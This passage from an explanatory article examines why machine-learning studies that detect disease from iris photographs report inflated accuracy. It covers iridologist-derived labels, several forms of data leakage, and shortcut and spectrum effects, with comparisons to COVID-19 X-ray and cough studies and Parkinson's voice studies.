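Some programs were trained on iridologists' opinions instead. Ahmed and Yaseen's review describes a 2020 system by Li and colleagues, who took pictures from a public iris database and sorted them into nine health categories using expert opinions from the Taiwan International Institute of Iridology. Their best network was 82.9% accurate. That figure measures how often the network agreed with the institute's experts, so it could reach 100% without the network detecting any disease.

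An invented example shows why. Suppose 200 people visit an iridologist, and blood tests show that 20 of them have diabetes. The iridologist is guessing and calls half of each group ill. A program trained on these verdicts copies the iridologist correctly nine times out of ten:

| Iridologist's verdict | Program's verdict | Diabetic by blood test | Not diabetic by blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill | 9 | 81 |
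| Ill | Healthy | 1 | 9 |
| Healthy | Ill | 1 | 9 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 9 | 81 |

The program's output matches the iridologist's diagnosis for 180 of the 200 people, so its developers could report 90% accuracy. But it labels 10 of the 20 people with diabetes and 90 of the 180 people without it as ill. That is half of each group, so its likelihood ratio is 1. More data or a better network would only make its output match the iridologist's diagnoses more often, and those diagnoses are guesses.

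In the masked kidney trial, one iridologist called 88% of the people ill. If a developer had used those verdicts as labels, a program that called everyone ill would have been 88% accurate against them.

A healthcare-kiosk program that Kusumaningtyas and colleagues published in 2021 to check people for diabetes and heart disease probably belongs in this group. It used the black-and-white method, with a cut-off calculated from 31 training images. According to Ahmed and Yaseen's review, its accuracy was 83.87% for diabetes and 80.65% for heart disease, which match 26 and 25 correct answers out of 31. The review does not give the source of the labels. However, Kusumaningtyas also co-wrote an earlier paper on a phone program for heart abnormalities, and its abstract, which Maujean and colleagues reprint, acknowledges help from "the iridology expert" at a clinic in Surabaya, Indonesia. If that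 expert also judged the kiosk's pictures, the 83.87% measures how often the program agreed with an iridologist, not how well it detected diabetes.

Amerifar and colleagues compared their 2016 program with an iridologist and found the two about equally accurate. The Australian reviewers excluded the study because its reference standard was the opinion of someone who was not a medical practitioner. Amerifar's abstract reports that the program classified 82% of people with kidney problems and 93% of healthy people correctly. Hussein and colleagues reported the same two percentages in 2013 for a kidney program that used medically diagnosed patients, so it is unclear which labels Amerifar's figures are based on.

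### Labels of unknown origin

For other studies, a reader cannot tell who decided the correct answers. Hareva and colleagues reported accuracies of 90% to 95% for diseases of the heart, lung, spleen and liver. Ahmed and Yaseen report that their pictures came from electronic books or the internet. The author of an iridology book chooses a picture because it shows the mark being described, so a program that recognises the mark has only learned the book's examples.

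Rachman and colleagues reported 96.67% for high cholesterol, using 30 pictures from UBIRIS, a collection made for research on identifying people. The review's summary of the study mentions no blood test. Someone may have chosen the "high cholesterol" pictures by looking for a pale ring in the iris, the same feature the program then looked for.

Yohannes (2020), in *Potential of heart disease detection based on iridology*, built a program to detect possible heart disease using a dataset of 110 pictures from a health care centre. Ahmed and Yaseen report that it was 95.45% accurate, which matches 21 correct answers out of 22. They do not mention how the centre diagnosed heart disease. The study is small but relevant if a cardiologist made the diagnoses, but if an iridologist did, it is another measure of agreement with iridologists. The Australian reviewers could record the reference standard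 only as an unspecified diagnosis for two other studies, one of diabetes and one of digestive disease.

When a paper leaves this out, readers should not assume that the researchers used a medical test. A blood test or scan makes a result more credible, so researchers who used one have a strong reason to report it.

### Is it circular to crop the pancreas zone?

Iuliano and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even when the labels are sound. In all three diabetes studies in their table, the researchers gave the program only the pancreas zone marked on an iridology chart. The reviewers call this circular, because the design assumes the accuracy of the chart it is supposed to test. The researchers did intend to test it. Samant and Agarwal (2017), in *Diagnosis of Diabetes Using Computer Methods*, state their objective as "to validate the use of iridology for the diagnosis of the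 diabetes".

The objection is correct, but cropping a zone does not create false accuracy. If the pancreas zone contains nothing related to diabetes, a program trained only on that zone with blood-test labels will be right about half the time when tested on new people, half of whom have diabetes. It makes no difference that the zone came from an invalid chart. Ahmed and Yaseen list a program that failed in this way. Its accuracy in detecting upper stomach disorders was 55% in 10 patients and 10 healthy people.

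Choosing the zone in advance is also good practice, because a researcher who tried every zone on the chart and reported the best one would probably find a high score by luck. Maujean and colleagues therefore considered only studies that had fixed the zone beforehand and left out those that were "fishing" for correlations. The other review, however, lists choosing the zone in advance as a flaw.

The chart implies that diabetes changes the pancreas zone but not the others. Cropping images to that zone can test whether it changes, but not whether the others do too. Similarly, a doctor who measured only the left hands of people with a fever would find them warmer than other people's left hands, but would be wrong to conclude that fever is located in the left hand. Diabetes might change the whole iris, or the diabetic group might be older than the healthy one, and any zone would then give a similar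 result. If the program failed, that would count against the chart, but its success could support the chart only if other zones did worse on the same people.

The studies do not even agree on where to look for diabetes:

| Source | Right eye | Left eye |
|---|---|---|
| Samant | 7 to 8 o'clock | 7 to 8 and 4 to 5 o'clock |
| Ahuja | 7 to 8 o'clock | 7 to 8 o'clock |
| Kiosk program | Not used | Around 4 o'clock |
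| Cross of Andreas, a sign from German iridology | Four openings, at 10, 20, 40 and 50 minutes | The same four positions |

Ahuja adds that some people's organs lie in slightly unusual positions, which can move the matching zone, so the kidney's zone may be anywhere between 6 and 7 o'clock. This flexibility makes the chart hard to prove wrong.

In 2018, Moradi and colleagues tested the cross of Andreas on pictures of 106 diabetic and 124 healthy eyes and reported 91.8% accuracy. They then searched the iris for more useful areas and found four near the cross that raised accuracy to 92.4%, or about one more correct picture out of 230. Classifiers have now reached reported accuracies above 80% using the pancreas zones, the area around 4 o'clock or the cross. The studies used different people and methods, so the comparison is weak, but the results fit a general difference between diabetic and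 healthy groups better than they fit a map with one correct place for the pancreas.

Some developers recognise part of this problem. Samant cautions that diabetes has known effects on the eye. Amerifar and colleagues wrote that validating iridology would require extensive studies of diseases that conventional medicine does not expect to show in the eye.

### Does software make iridology objective?

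The developers mainly argue that reading an iris by eye is slow, subjective and dependent on the reader's experience, whereas a program applies the same rule to everyone. They are right about human readers. Iuliano and colleagues report that studies have consistently found poor agreement among iridologists, both on the features they see in an iris and on the diagnoses they give. Software would also be cheap and painless. Samant notes that more than 30% of people with diabetes in India are undiagnosed, and hopes that a handheld device could help in rural areas where testing is unavailable.

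Software removes the variation between human readers, but its answers can still be consistently wrong. Developers choose the iris chart, the zone and the labels. When one iridologist supplies the labels, the program learns to reproduce that person's opinions.

Samant also argues that the masked trials used small samples and no modern machine learning, and reports knowing of no negative result since computer vision improved. But the kidney trial had 143 participants, more than many of the machine-learning studies. The 55% result for stomach disorders, published in the same year as the thesis, is a negative finding. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results for a program that does not work.

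Several developers describe their results cautiously. According to Iuliano and colleagues, Samant and Agarwal called one of their 2018 papers a pilot study, and Bansal's team acknowledged possible reporting bias. Padmasini and colleagues, who reported 83.33% accuracy in detecting kidney abnormalities from 24 images, wrote that they needed more images before they could claim iridology as a diagnostic tool.

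### How the Australian reviewers rated these studies

Maujean and colleagues appraised six machine-learning studies separately from the masked trials. Four covered diabetes, one kidney disease and one liver disease. They concluded that the researchers were developing algorithms rather than testing iridology as it is practised. All six studies had information missing, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias unclear in each. They also criticised many of the studies for comparing their results with those of other programs without considering bias in the earlier work.

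Three of the diabetes studies were by Samant and Agarwal, and the reviewers had "significant concerns" about the accuracy and reliability of the information in them. Some participant characteristics were identical across papers with different numbers of people. In the two 2018 papers, the diabetic groups of 100 and 180 people have the same average age, 53.32 years, and the healthy groups of 100 and 158 people both average 52.86. In the 2019 paper, 53.32 is instead the average age of the 84 healthy people.

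The authors did not indicate that the same people had taken part in more than one study. The reviewers had too little information to tell, and they describe the data as "potentially incorrect and/or duplicated". Overlapping recruitment or a mistake in copying a table could explain the repetition. The four diabetes studies list 952 participants in total, but if the three Samant and Agarwal groups overlap completely, there are only about 490 different people.

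The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for diabetes and liver disease and low for kidney disease. The difference between the kidney and liver ratings may be an error, because the reviewers lowered both by two levels, which should leave both at "low". The liver table also mentions diabetes and blood glucose tests by mistake.

Someone could easily misuse the kidney rating. The reviewers write that there is low-certainty evidence that machine learning "can accurately diagnose kidney disease", and they had also concluded, with low certainty, that iridology does not work. The ratings are the same, but the evidence against iridology is stronger because it comes from masked trials. Muzamil and colleagues reported that their kidney program was 96.8% accurate for 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people, but the Australian reviewers note that the developers had not tested it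 on an independent sample. The reviewers judged the risk of bias unclear but did not lower the rating for it, so "low" is generous.

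## Test data that leak into training

Even when the labels come from a blood test, a classifier's accuracy means little if the test data influenced its training. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the classifier receives information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. The published accuracy is then higher than a clinic would see, often by a wide margin, and readers cannot detect the leakage from the accuracy figure alone.

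The mistake is common. In 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Their list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts come only from papers that someone checked, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all machine-learning papers have the problem.

### Choosing features before splitting the data

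Many iris programs, like Samant's, keep only the measurements that best separate patients from healthy people. If researchers choose these measurements using data from everyone, and only then divide people into training and test groups, the test data have already influenced the classifier's design.

A simulation in a statistics textbook shows how much this can inflate accuracy. It used 50 imaginary samples, 25 in each of two classes, and gave each one 5,000 random numbers unrelated to its class, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new samples. It then selected the 100 numbers that correlated most strongly with the classes across all 50 samples. Using only those 100, it cross-validated a simple classifier that gave each test sample the class of the most similar training sample. Over 50 repetitions, the classifier appeared to be 97% accurate on average.

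With only 50 samples and 5,000 numbers per sample, about 100 of the numbers will have a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more with the classes by chance. The authors selected those 100 using all 50 samples, so the chance correlations were also present in the samples they later held back. When they took ten samples at random and calculated the correlations of the 100 numbers in those ten alone, the average was 0.28 instead of the expected zero.

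Researchers can prevent this leak by splitting the samples before they choose the 100 numbers. In each round of cross-validation, they should choose the numbers again using only the training samples, train the classifier, and then test it on the held-back samples. With this procedure, the correlations in the held-back samples averaged about zero. In a related simulation with 20 samples and 500 random numbers, cross-validation that repeated the choice in every round gave an average error of about 50%, which is the right answer, although single runs varied a lot. Cross-validation itself works, but steps that researchers take before it starts can make its results invalid.

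One exception is that researchers may discard measurements before splitting the data if they ignore the labels, for example by dropping measurements that hardly vary from person to person.

The same error occurs in real projects. *A Case Study*, from an online textbook on choosing features, describes a researcher who had 75 samples from each of two classes, with about 10,000 measurements per sample, and wanted at least 80% accuracy. Cross-validation gave just under 60%. The researcher then used the same samples to select the 300 measurements that best separated the classes, and a plot of those measurements showed two almost completely separate groups. That separation was due to chance, and the estimate of just under 60% was the valid one.

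In one iris study, Rehman and colleagues chose features with a t-test, which ranks measurements by how clearly they separate the groups. They reported about 98% accuracy in detecting chronic liver disease among 453 patients and 426 healthy people. Maujean and colleagues note that nobody had tested the program on independent data. If the t-test used all 879 people, some of the reported accuracy comes from leakage.

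How much this mistake inflates accuracy depends on the number of measurements and people. Samant had 180 measurements per person and 338 people, a much safer ratio than 5,000 to 50. If all 180 measurements were independent noise, and Samant ranked them on everyone and kept the best 50, each of the 50 would differ between the groups by about 0.17 standard deviations by chance. Added together, they would separate the groups by about 0.17 × √50 = 1.2 standard deviations, and a simple rule would be right about 73% of the time. Real texture measurements overlap heavily, which would lower that figure. This mistake alone would not produce 90% accuracy from noise, but it could turn a weak result into a respectable one.

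### The same person on both sides of the split

Researchers often take several pictures of each person. If they then divide the pictures at random, some people will have one picture in the training set and another in the test set. The classifier can label the second picture correctly by recognising the person and repeating the one it learned from the first.

Irises make this especially easy. *Deep Learning for Iris Recognition* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that the iris is so good for identifying people because its pattern is stable, rich in spots, stripes and filaments, and different in every eye, even between identical twins or the two eyes of one person. A program trained to tell which irises belong to diabetic people can also use these patterns to memorise individual eyes.

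Developers of iris classifiers also borrow tools from identification, such as Daugman's method of unrolling the iris. In 2009, Ramlee and Ranjit based their cholesterol detection program directly on two published iris recognition systems. Software designed to tell people apart will do so whether or not they have a disease.

The public collections of iris pictures hold many pictures of each person, because people who work on recognition need them. These figures come from Yin and colleagues, with the averages calculated from their totals:

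| Collection | People | Pictures | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IITD | 224 | 2,240 | 10 |
| CASIA-V4-Interval | 249 | 2,639 | 11 |
| CASIA-V4-Thousand | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| UBIRIS.v2 | 261 | 11,102 | 43 |
| ND-IRIS-0405 | 356 | 64,980 | 183 |

Researchers who label pictures from a collection with several pictures per person as healthy or ill have to keep all of each person's pictures in either the training set or the test set. If Li and colleagues split their public collection by picture, some of their network's 82.9% agreement with iridologists could have come from memorizing the experts' label for each eye.

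### Forty-nine people, three pictures each

A diabetes program that Velia and Saputro published in 2020 shows how large the effect could be. They took three pictures each of 35 healthy people and 14 people with diabetes, using a camera made for iridologists. They trained a convolutional neural network on the pictures and reported an accuracy of 96.43%. Velia and Saputro do not say in the abstract, which Maujean and colleagues reprint, how they divided the pictures between training and testing.

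Suppose the 147 pictures, three per person, are split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The person in a test picture is new to the network only if both of that person's other pictures also landed in the test set. The chance is about 20% × 20%, or 4%. So about 96% of the test pictures show someone who also appears in the training set, labeled with the right answer.

Now imagine a network that knows nothing about diabetes but recognises every person perfectly. It gets the 96% right from memory. For the remaining 4% it has nothing to go on, so it answers "healthy", which is correct for 35 of every 49 people, or 71%. Its accuracy is

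96% + 4% × 71% ≈ 99%

A network that recognised only nine out of ten of the people it had seen before, and called everyone else healthy, would still score about 96%, almost exactly the published figure. If Velia and Saputro had tested only on people whose data were not used in training, both networks would have scored about 71%, the same as a program that calls everyone healthy.

The reported accuracy of 96.43% suggests that the researchers split the pictures individually rather than by person. It matches 27 correct answers out of 28, and in a dataset of this size, only a test set whose size is a multiple of 28 can produce that percentage. Holding out whole people, with three pictures each, would also make the size a multiple of three, so the test set would need at least 84 pictures, more than half of the total. A test set of 28, about 19% of the total, looks much more likely, and 28 pictures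 cannot consist of complete sets of three. This is not proof, because the researchers may have discarded some pictures or averaged several results.

In a more extreme case from the same research group, Putri and Saputro (2019) photographed 15 healthy people and 11 people with diabetes up to three times each and ended up with 201 images, nearly eight per person. They probably reached that number by cutting one pancreas zone from the right eye and two from the left. Crops from a single photograph share the same light, focus and iris colour. After a random 80/20 split, almost every test image would have another image of the same person in the training set.

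Putri and Saputro reported 95.74% accuracy on the training data and 92.57% on the test data. A program that has merely memorised its training examples should do much worse on new ones, so researchers usually take a small gap like this as a good sign. But when the test images show the same people as the training images, memorising helps on both sets, and the gap can stay small even if the program would do much worse on new people.

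If each person has m pictures and a share t of all pictures goes into the test set, the share of test pictures with another picture of the same person in training is about 1 − t^(m−1). With a 20% test set, that is 80% for two pictures per person and practically 100% for ten. Making rotated or brightened copies of photographs before the split, as Fernandez-Grandon and colleagues may have done, has the same effect, because the copies also show the same person.

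This kind of leakage cannot explain the best-known diabetes studies. Samant combined both eyes into a single set of numbers per person, so no one could appear in both the training and test data. The first thing to check in an iris paper is therefore the number of pictures per person, because this leakage cannot occur if there is only one.

### What researchers have measured in scans

Nobody appears to have measured identity leakage in an iridology classifier, but researchers have measured it in medical scans, where the problem is the same. A brain scan consists of many thin slices, and neighbouring slices of one brain look nearly identical. In 2021 Yagis and colleagues trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from single slices, dividing the data into training and test sets either by slice or by person. Dividing by slice raised the apparent accuracy by 29% to 55%,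 depending on the dataset.

They then assigned the labels at random, so the labels had no relation to disease. The networks were right 50% of the time when the data were divided by person and about 96% of the time when the data were divided by slice. This experiment used real images, and its result was nearly the same as that of the 49-person calculation.

Tampu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022 on optical coherence tomography, a type of scan that shows tissue in layers. They used two widely used collections of retinal scans and one of breast tissue scans. Careless splitting raised the accuracy by 5% to 30%. Many claimed improvements over earlier work are smaller than 5%.

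### Synthetic patients

In many medical datasets one group is much smaller than the other. A classifier trained on such data tends to favour the larger group, so researchers often create extra examples of the smaller one, which they call oversampling. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes a real patient's record, finds another patient with similar values, and invents a record somewhere between them:

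new = a + λ · (b − a)

Here a and b are the two real records and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If patient a has a value of 10, patient b has 14 and λ is 0.25, the invented patient has a value of 11.

Creating artificial patient records from existing ones is a reasonable way to prepare training data. It causes leakage if researchers do it before splitting the data, because an artificial record can then end up in the test set while the records it came from are in the training set.

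Research on preterm birth provides the clearest case. A public database holds recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm delivery. Several teams reported nearly perfect predictions from these recordings. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), Vandewiele and colleagues at Ghent University argued that the teams had oversampled before splitting the data. The Ghent researchers showed the bias on two artificial datasets, reproduced published results that contained the flaw, and measured how the same methods perform without it. According to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), the Ghent group reproduced 11 papers and concluded that early oversampling was the most likely cause of the high scores.

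Balancing the groups in this database requires 224 synthetic preterm records, about six for each real one, so 85% of the preterm records are synthetic. In ten-fold cross-validation, about 99% of the synthetic records in a test fold have at least one of their two source records in the training data, labeled preterm. Term records have no such closely related records there. A classifier can therefore score high by learning that a record closely related to one in the training data is preterm, without any information about pregnancy.

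Several iris datasets, including Ahuja's and the one in Samant and Agarwal's 2019 study, have groups of unequal size, which can lead researchers to oversample. When a paper reports equal groups, readers should check whether the groups contain only real people or were balanced by oversampling.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers have to choose a classifier's settings, such as the number of features or the size of the network, and they normally try several and keep the best. If they judge the options by their results on the test set, the test set has become part of training. The setting they keep may have scored best because a few of the test pictures happened to suit it.

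In 2015 Herlambang and colleagues tested a liver program on 35 images, using neural networks of four sizes. The networks got 27, 28, 31 and 32 images right, for accuracies of 77.14%, 80%, 88.57% and 91.42%. Herlambang and colleagues presented the last figure as their best result and attributed the rise to the growing size of the network. The best network got five more images right than the worst. They would have needed a second set of images, not used to choose the network, to find out whether the largest one was really better.

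Yohannes reported an accuracy of "up to 95.45%" on 22 test images for one combination of four settings. The words "up to" suggest that other combinations did worse on the same images.

Some researchers choose the test setup that gives the highest score. Wibawa and colleagues photographed 61 dialysis patients and 21 healthy volunteers for a kidney program. Their best reported figures came from using 90% of the data for training, which leaves about eight people for testing if they divided the data by person. Ahmed and Yaseen varied the number of cross-validation folds "to optimize performance" and reported the highest accuracy. But the number of folds only determines how researchers estimate accuracy and is not part of the program a clinic would use. More folds mean more training data in each round, which can help a little, but choosing the number that gives the highest score also inflates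 the estimate. The amount of inflation depends on the number of options and the size of the test set, and is calculated in a later section.

Test data can also leak gradually, even if no single researcher tunes on them. When several teams use the same small collection and each publishes only if it beats the previous score, the field as a whole tunes its methods to that collection. Ahuja reused 59 of Bansal's images, and with so few, getting a few more right by chance would be enough to show an improvement.

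### Inputs that give away the diagnosis

Leakage can also occur when the training and test data are perfectly separated. A classifier may receive information that exists only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of predicting high blood pressure from data that include whether the person takes drugs for it.

Samant and Agarwal's 2019 study used 20 personal details, including an input of this kind, which was whether the person took medicine for any chronic disease. People with diagnosed diabetes usually do, because diabetes is a chronic disease. People who do not yet know they have diabetes take no medicine for it, so this input would be least useful for the people a screening program is supposed to find.

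Neither cross-validation nor a test at another hospital would reveal this problem, because patients everywhere take medicine for their illness. Readers have to check whether each input would be available, and would look the same, before the diagnosis. A difference in camera or lighting between the two groups has a similar effect, but it comes from how researchers recruit and photograph people, which the next section covers.

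### How to prevent leakage

The researchers should first split the people in the study, rather than the pictures, into training and test groups. All of one person's pictures, including those of both eyes, repeated photographs and altered copies, go in the same group. The researchers should then set the test group aside and carry out every later step on the training group alone.

Small studies can rarely spare a separate test group, so they need nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another. In each outer round, the researchers hold back a tenth of the people. They cross-validate within the remaining nine tenths to choose the features and settings, train one classifier with them, and score it once on the held-back tenth. Trying 90 combinations, as Samant did, would take 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500 training runs with five inner folds and ten outer ones, plus ten more for the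 final classifiers. An ordinary computer can do this easily for a few hundred people with 180 numbers each.

| Form of leakage | How to prevent it | What the paper must state |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features before splitting | Choose them again in each round, from the training people only | When the researchers chose the features, and from whose data |
| Same person on both sides | Divide people, not pictures | The number of people and of pictures in each part, and that no person is in both |
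| Oversampling or copying before splitting | Create new examples after the split, from training people only | How many real people of each class were in the test data |
| Tuning on the test set | Use nested cross-validation, or a final test set that researchers score once | Every setting they tried, and which data decided between them |
| Inputs that give away the diagnosis | Remove anything that follows from the diagnosis | The full list of inputs and when someone recorded each one |

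Anyone with the data and the code can also run the check that Yagis and colleagues used, which is to shuffle the labels among the people, give all of a person's pictures the same new label, and repeat the whole analysis from the first step. The new labels are unrelated to the pictures, so the accuracy should fall to the level expected from guessing. If it stays high, the procedure leaks. This check detects the first four forms in the table but not the last, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the diagnosis and the medicine.

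External validation, which tests a model on new people, reveals the same four problems because those people played no part in training. Iuliano and colleagues found that none of the three diabetes studies in their table had been externally validated. They warn that the accuracies were measured only within each dataset and that readers should not treat them as validated diagnostic accuracy.

A study can therefore report ten-fold cross-validation and still make any of the mistakes in this section. The Australian reviewers initially considered any machine-learning study that tested on a separate set of images, and they counted cross-validation as meeting that condition, so it did not rule out these mistakes. Readers also cannot count on getting missing details later. Maujean and colleagues wrote to eight authors whose reports lacked key information, and none replied.

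## Differences between patients and controls that are not the disease

A study can avoid every form of leakage and still report a higher accuracy than its method would achieve in a clinic. Researchers often recruit patients in one place and healthy volunteers in another, so the two groups may differ in age, the camera used, or how many other illnesses they have. These differences affect the training and test data equally, so no way of splitting the people into training and test sets removes them.

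One problem these differences cause is the shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the dataset but is not the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks in photographs of skin and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a program that recognises drains finds people whom doctors have already diagnosed. In experiments on two large X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers left out the pictures with drains.

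The other problem is the spectrum effect, in which the program does detect the disease, but the study includes only people who are easy to classify, such as patients who have been ill for years and healthy volunteers.

### Long-standing patients and healthy volunteers

Suppose a program flags 95% of people with long-standing disease but only 50% of people with early disease. It also wrongly flags 5% of healthy volunteers and 30% of people who have some other illness. These numbers are invented:

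| | Study: long-standing patients and healthy volunteers | Clinic: 70% of patients at an early stage, half of the others ill with something else |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 63.5% |
| Specificity | 95% | 82.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 19 | 3.6 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result, if 10% have it | 68% | 29% |

The program is the same in both columns and uses no shortcut. Only the people are different.

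All six machine-learning studies that Maujean and colleagues appraised in detail recruited patients and controls separately. In Samant and Agarwal's study of 338 people, only 35 of the 180 patients had been diabetic for less than two years. The kidney studies used even more extreme groups. Hussein's team compared controls with people whose kidney filtration rate was 29 or lower, and Muzamil's patients had rates below 30. A healthy young adult has a rate of 90 or more. Screening would be most useful for people with rates between 30 and 90, but neither study shows how its program would classify them.

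The spectrum effect is strongest when researchers sort people by the sign that the program looks for. *Automated Diabetic Screening via Anterior Segment Ocular Imaging* (2026) describes a diabetes program that used 2,640 photographs of the front of the eye. The study defined "normal" people as having healthy blood sugar and no visible changes in the iris or the surface vessels of the eye, and people with "uncontrolled" diabetes as having high blood sugar and visible changes. If the researchers applied these definitions when they sorted people, a program that detects the changes was bound to do well. A healthy person with red eyes would fit neither group, nor would someone with uncontrolled diabetes and normal-looking eyes, but any clinic could see both.

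### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020 several teams reported programs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Because X-rays of the new disease were scarce, they took the infected patients from one collection and the uninfected from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on data combined in the same way to find out what it relied on. Their uninfected patients came from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital, and their infected patients came from 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. They kept all of each patient's X-rays on the same side of the split, so the identity leakage described in the previous section could not occur.

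Every systematic difference between the two collections also perfectly separated patients from controls. Janizek explained that a program trained on such data can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology" (Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, 2021).

The network did well on new X-rays from the same two collections but lost half of its performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained a second network on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because both groups came from one region. It also did well on its own data and poorly on the first network's data. The uninfected Spanish patients all came from one hospital and the infected ones from several, in different years, and these differences may have been enough to create shortcuts.

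DeGrave and colleagues tested particular shortcuts by editing X-rays in ways that added no sign of infection to the lungs. X-rays carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style varied between the collections. When the researchers swapped these letters between one infected and one uninfected patient, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. In another uninfected patient's X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in infected patients' X-rays, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

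The spectrum effect could also have caused the drop in performance. Journals probably publish X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests and might have had clear lungs. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

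### Voices, coughs and COVID-19

Other teams tried to detect COVID-19 from sound. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers published by July 2022 that supported the idea, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. For their own study, part of the British government's response to the pandemic, they recorded 67,842 people with laboratory results between March 2021 and March 2022, 23,514 of whom were infected. Each person read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, and coughed. The sentence gave better predictions than the coughs. When the researchers divided the people at random into training and test groups, the best program had an AUC of 0.846.

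Many participants came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Many of the uninfected participants came from a survey that tested a random sample of the public. Symptoms and infection were therefore much more strongly correlated in the dataset (0.66) than in a population where 2% of people are infected (0.15). A program that could detect the sound of a sore throat or a blocked nose would have scored well without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

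To remove this advantage, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The two groups had equal numbers in every combination of recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers about symptoms and asthma. On this set the AUC fell to 0.619. Using matched people for training too raised it only to 0.635.

Matching also removes some real evidence, because COVID-19 does cause coughs and sore throats. The 0.846 was therefore partly genuine, but people can report a cough without recording it. So the researchers compared the program with a short questionnaire about symptoms and details such as age and gender, using a test set that resembled the general population. The questionnaire had an AUC of 0.757, the recordings had 0.733, and the two together had 0.787, so the recordings added a little. In another team's dataset the gap was larger, with 0.81 for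 the questionnaire and 0.68 for the recordings.

### Age and other shortcuts in newer studies

Six years after the first COVID-19 programs, researchers still find datasets in which patients and controls differ in more than the disease. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, examined a public collection of voice recordings in which the people with Parkinson's disease were 72 years old on average and the controls were 45. They trained a neural network with 86 million adjustable numbers on the recordings and compared it with a simple formula that used only a person's age.

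| People tested | AUC of the voice program | AUC of age alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 252 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| 151 people aged 55 to 85 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| 129 people aged 60 to 80 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| 28 pairs matched by age and sex | 0.760 | 0.504 |

In the full group, the network was no more accurate than a formula based on age alone. Among people of similar age, it kept much of its accuracy while the age formula fell to near chance, so the voice probably carries some sign of Parkinson's disease. Another flaw was that all 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's data were patients. Among Americans aged 60 to 80, the network's AUC was 0.726, the figure that Shukla and colleagues consider least distorted. They could not make this correction for dementia because only two American dementia patients were in that age range.

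Of 13 published studies of voice and Parkinson's disease, seven reported the ages of both patients and controls, and none compared its program with a prediction based on age alone. Newcomers at a summer school had spotted the age gap between the two groups within hours.

A program can estimate a person's age or sex even when nobody supplies it. *RoentMod*, a 2026 article on chest X-rays, lists age, sex, body size, medical devices and the markings of particular hospitals among the shortcuts that programs can read from an image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work in which Alzheimer's programs used signs of sex and race that people could not see in the brain scans. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a disease more common in one sex in the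 training data, and the program came to rely on sex.

Large networks already trained on huge numbers of pictures need data from fewer patients, but *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains that they can still use features unrelated to the disease.

### Possible shortcuts in iris pictures

Age would be a powerful shortcut in an iris study, because type 2 diabetes is more common in older people. Suppose the diabetic group averaged 60 years and the volunteers 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. Calling everyone over 50 diabetic and everyone else non-diabetic would be right about 84% of the time, close to the accuracy of many published iris programs. Researchers have also trained programs to tell men from women by the iris alone, and *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images* (2025) surveys this work.

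Samant and Agarwal reported groups that were well balanced by age and sex. In their study of 338 people, the average ages of the diabetic and healthy groups differed by less than six months, and the groups were 57% and 58% men. With an age difference this small, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.51. Their other two studies were similarly balanced. The Australian reviewers doubted the reliability of the data in these papers, so the figures need checking. If the figures are correct, neither age nor sex can explain the 90% accuracy.

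For other shortcuts the record is patchy:

| Possible shortcut | Documented | Only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Samant and Agarwal balanced both. Bansal's groups had similar numbers of men and women | Muzamil's kidney study and Rehman's liver study reported neither. The reviewers list ages for Bansal's diabetic group only |
| Camera | In a public collection of diseased eyes, the type of camera depended on the condition of the eye | Anyone who combines pictures from several collections could create the same link |
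| Clinic | Muzamil's team used two hospitals and Rehman's used three | Patients and controls may have come from different hospitals |
| Lighting | None | Phone photographs, such as those of Damodaran and colleagues, could differ if the groups sat in different rooms |
| Eye surgery | Two people in Bansal's study had had it | Diabetes makes cataracts more common, so a program could learn the traces of an operation |

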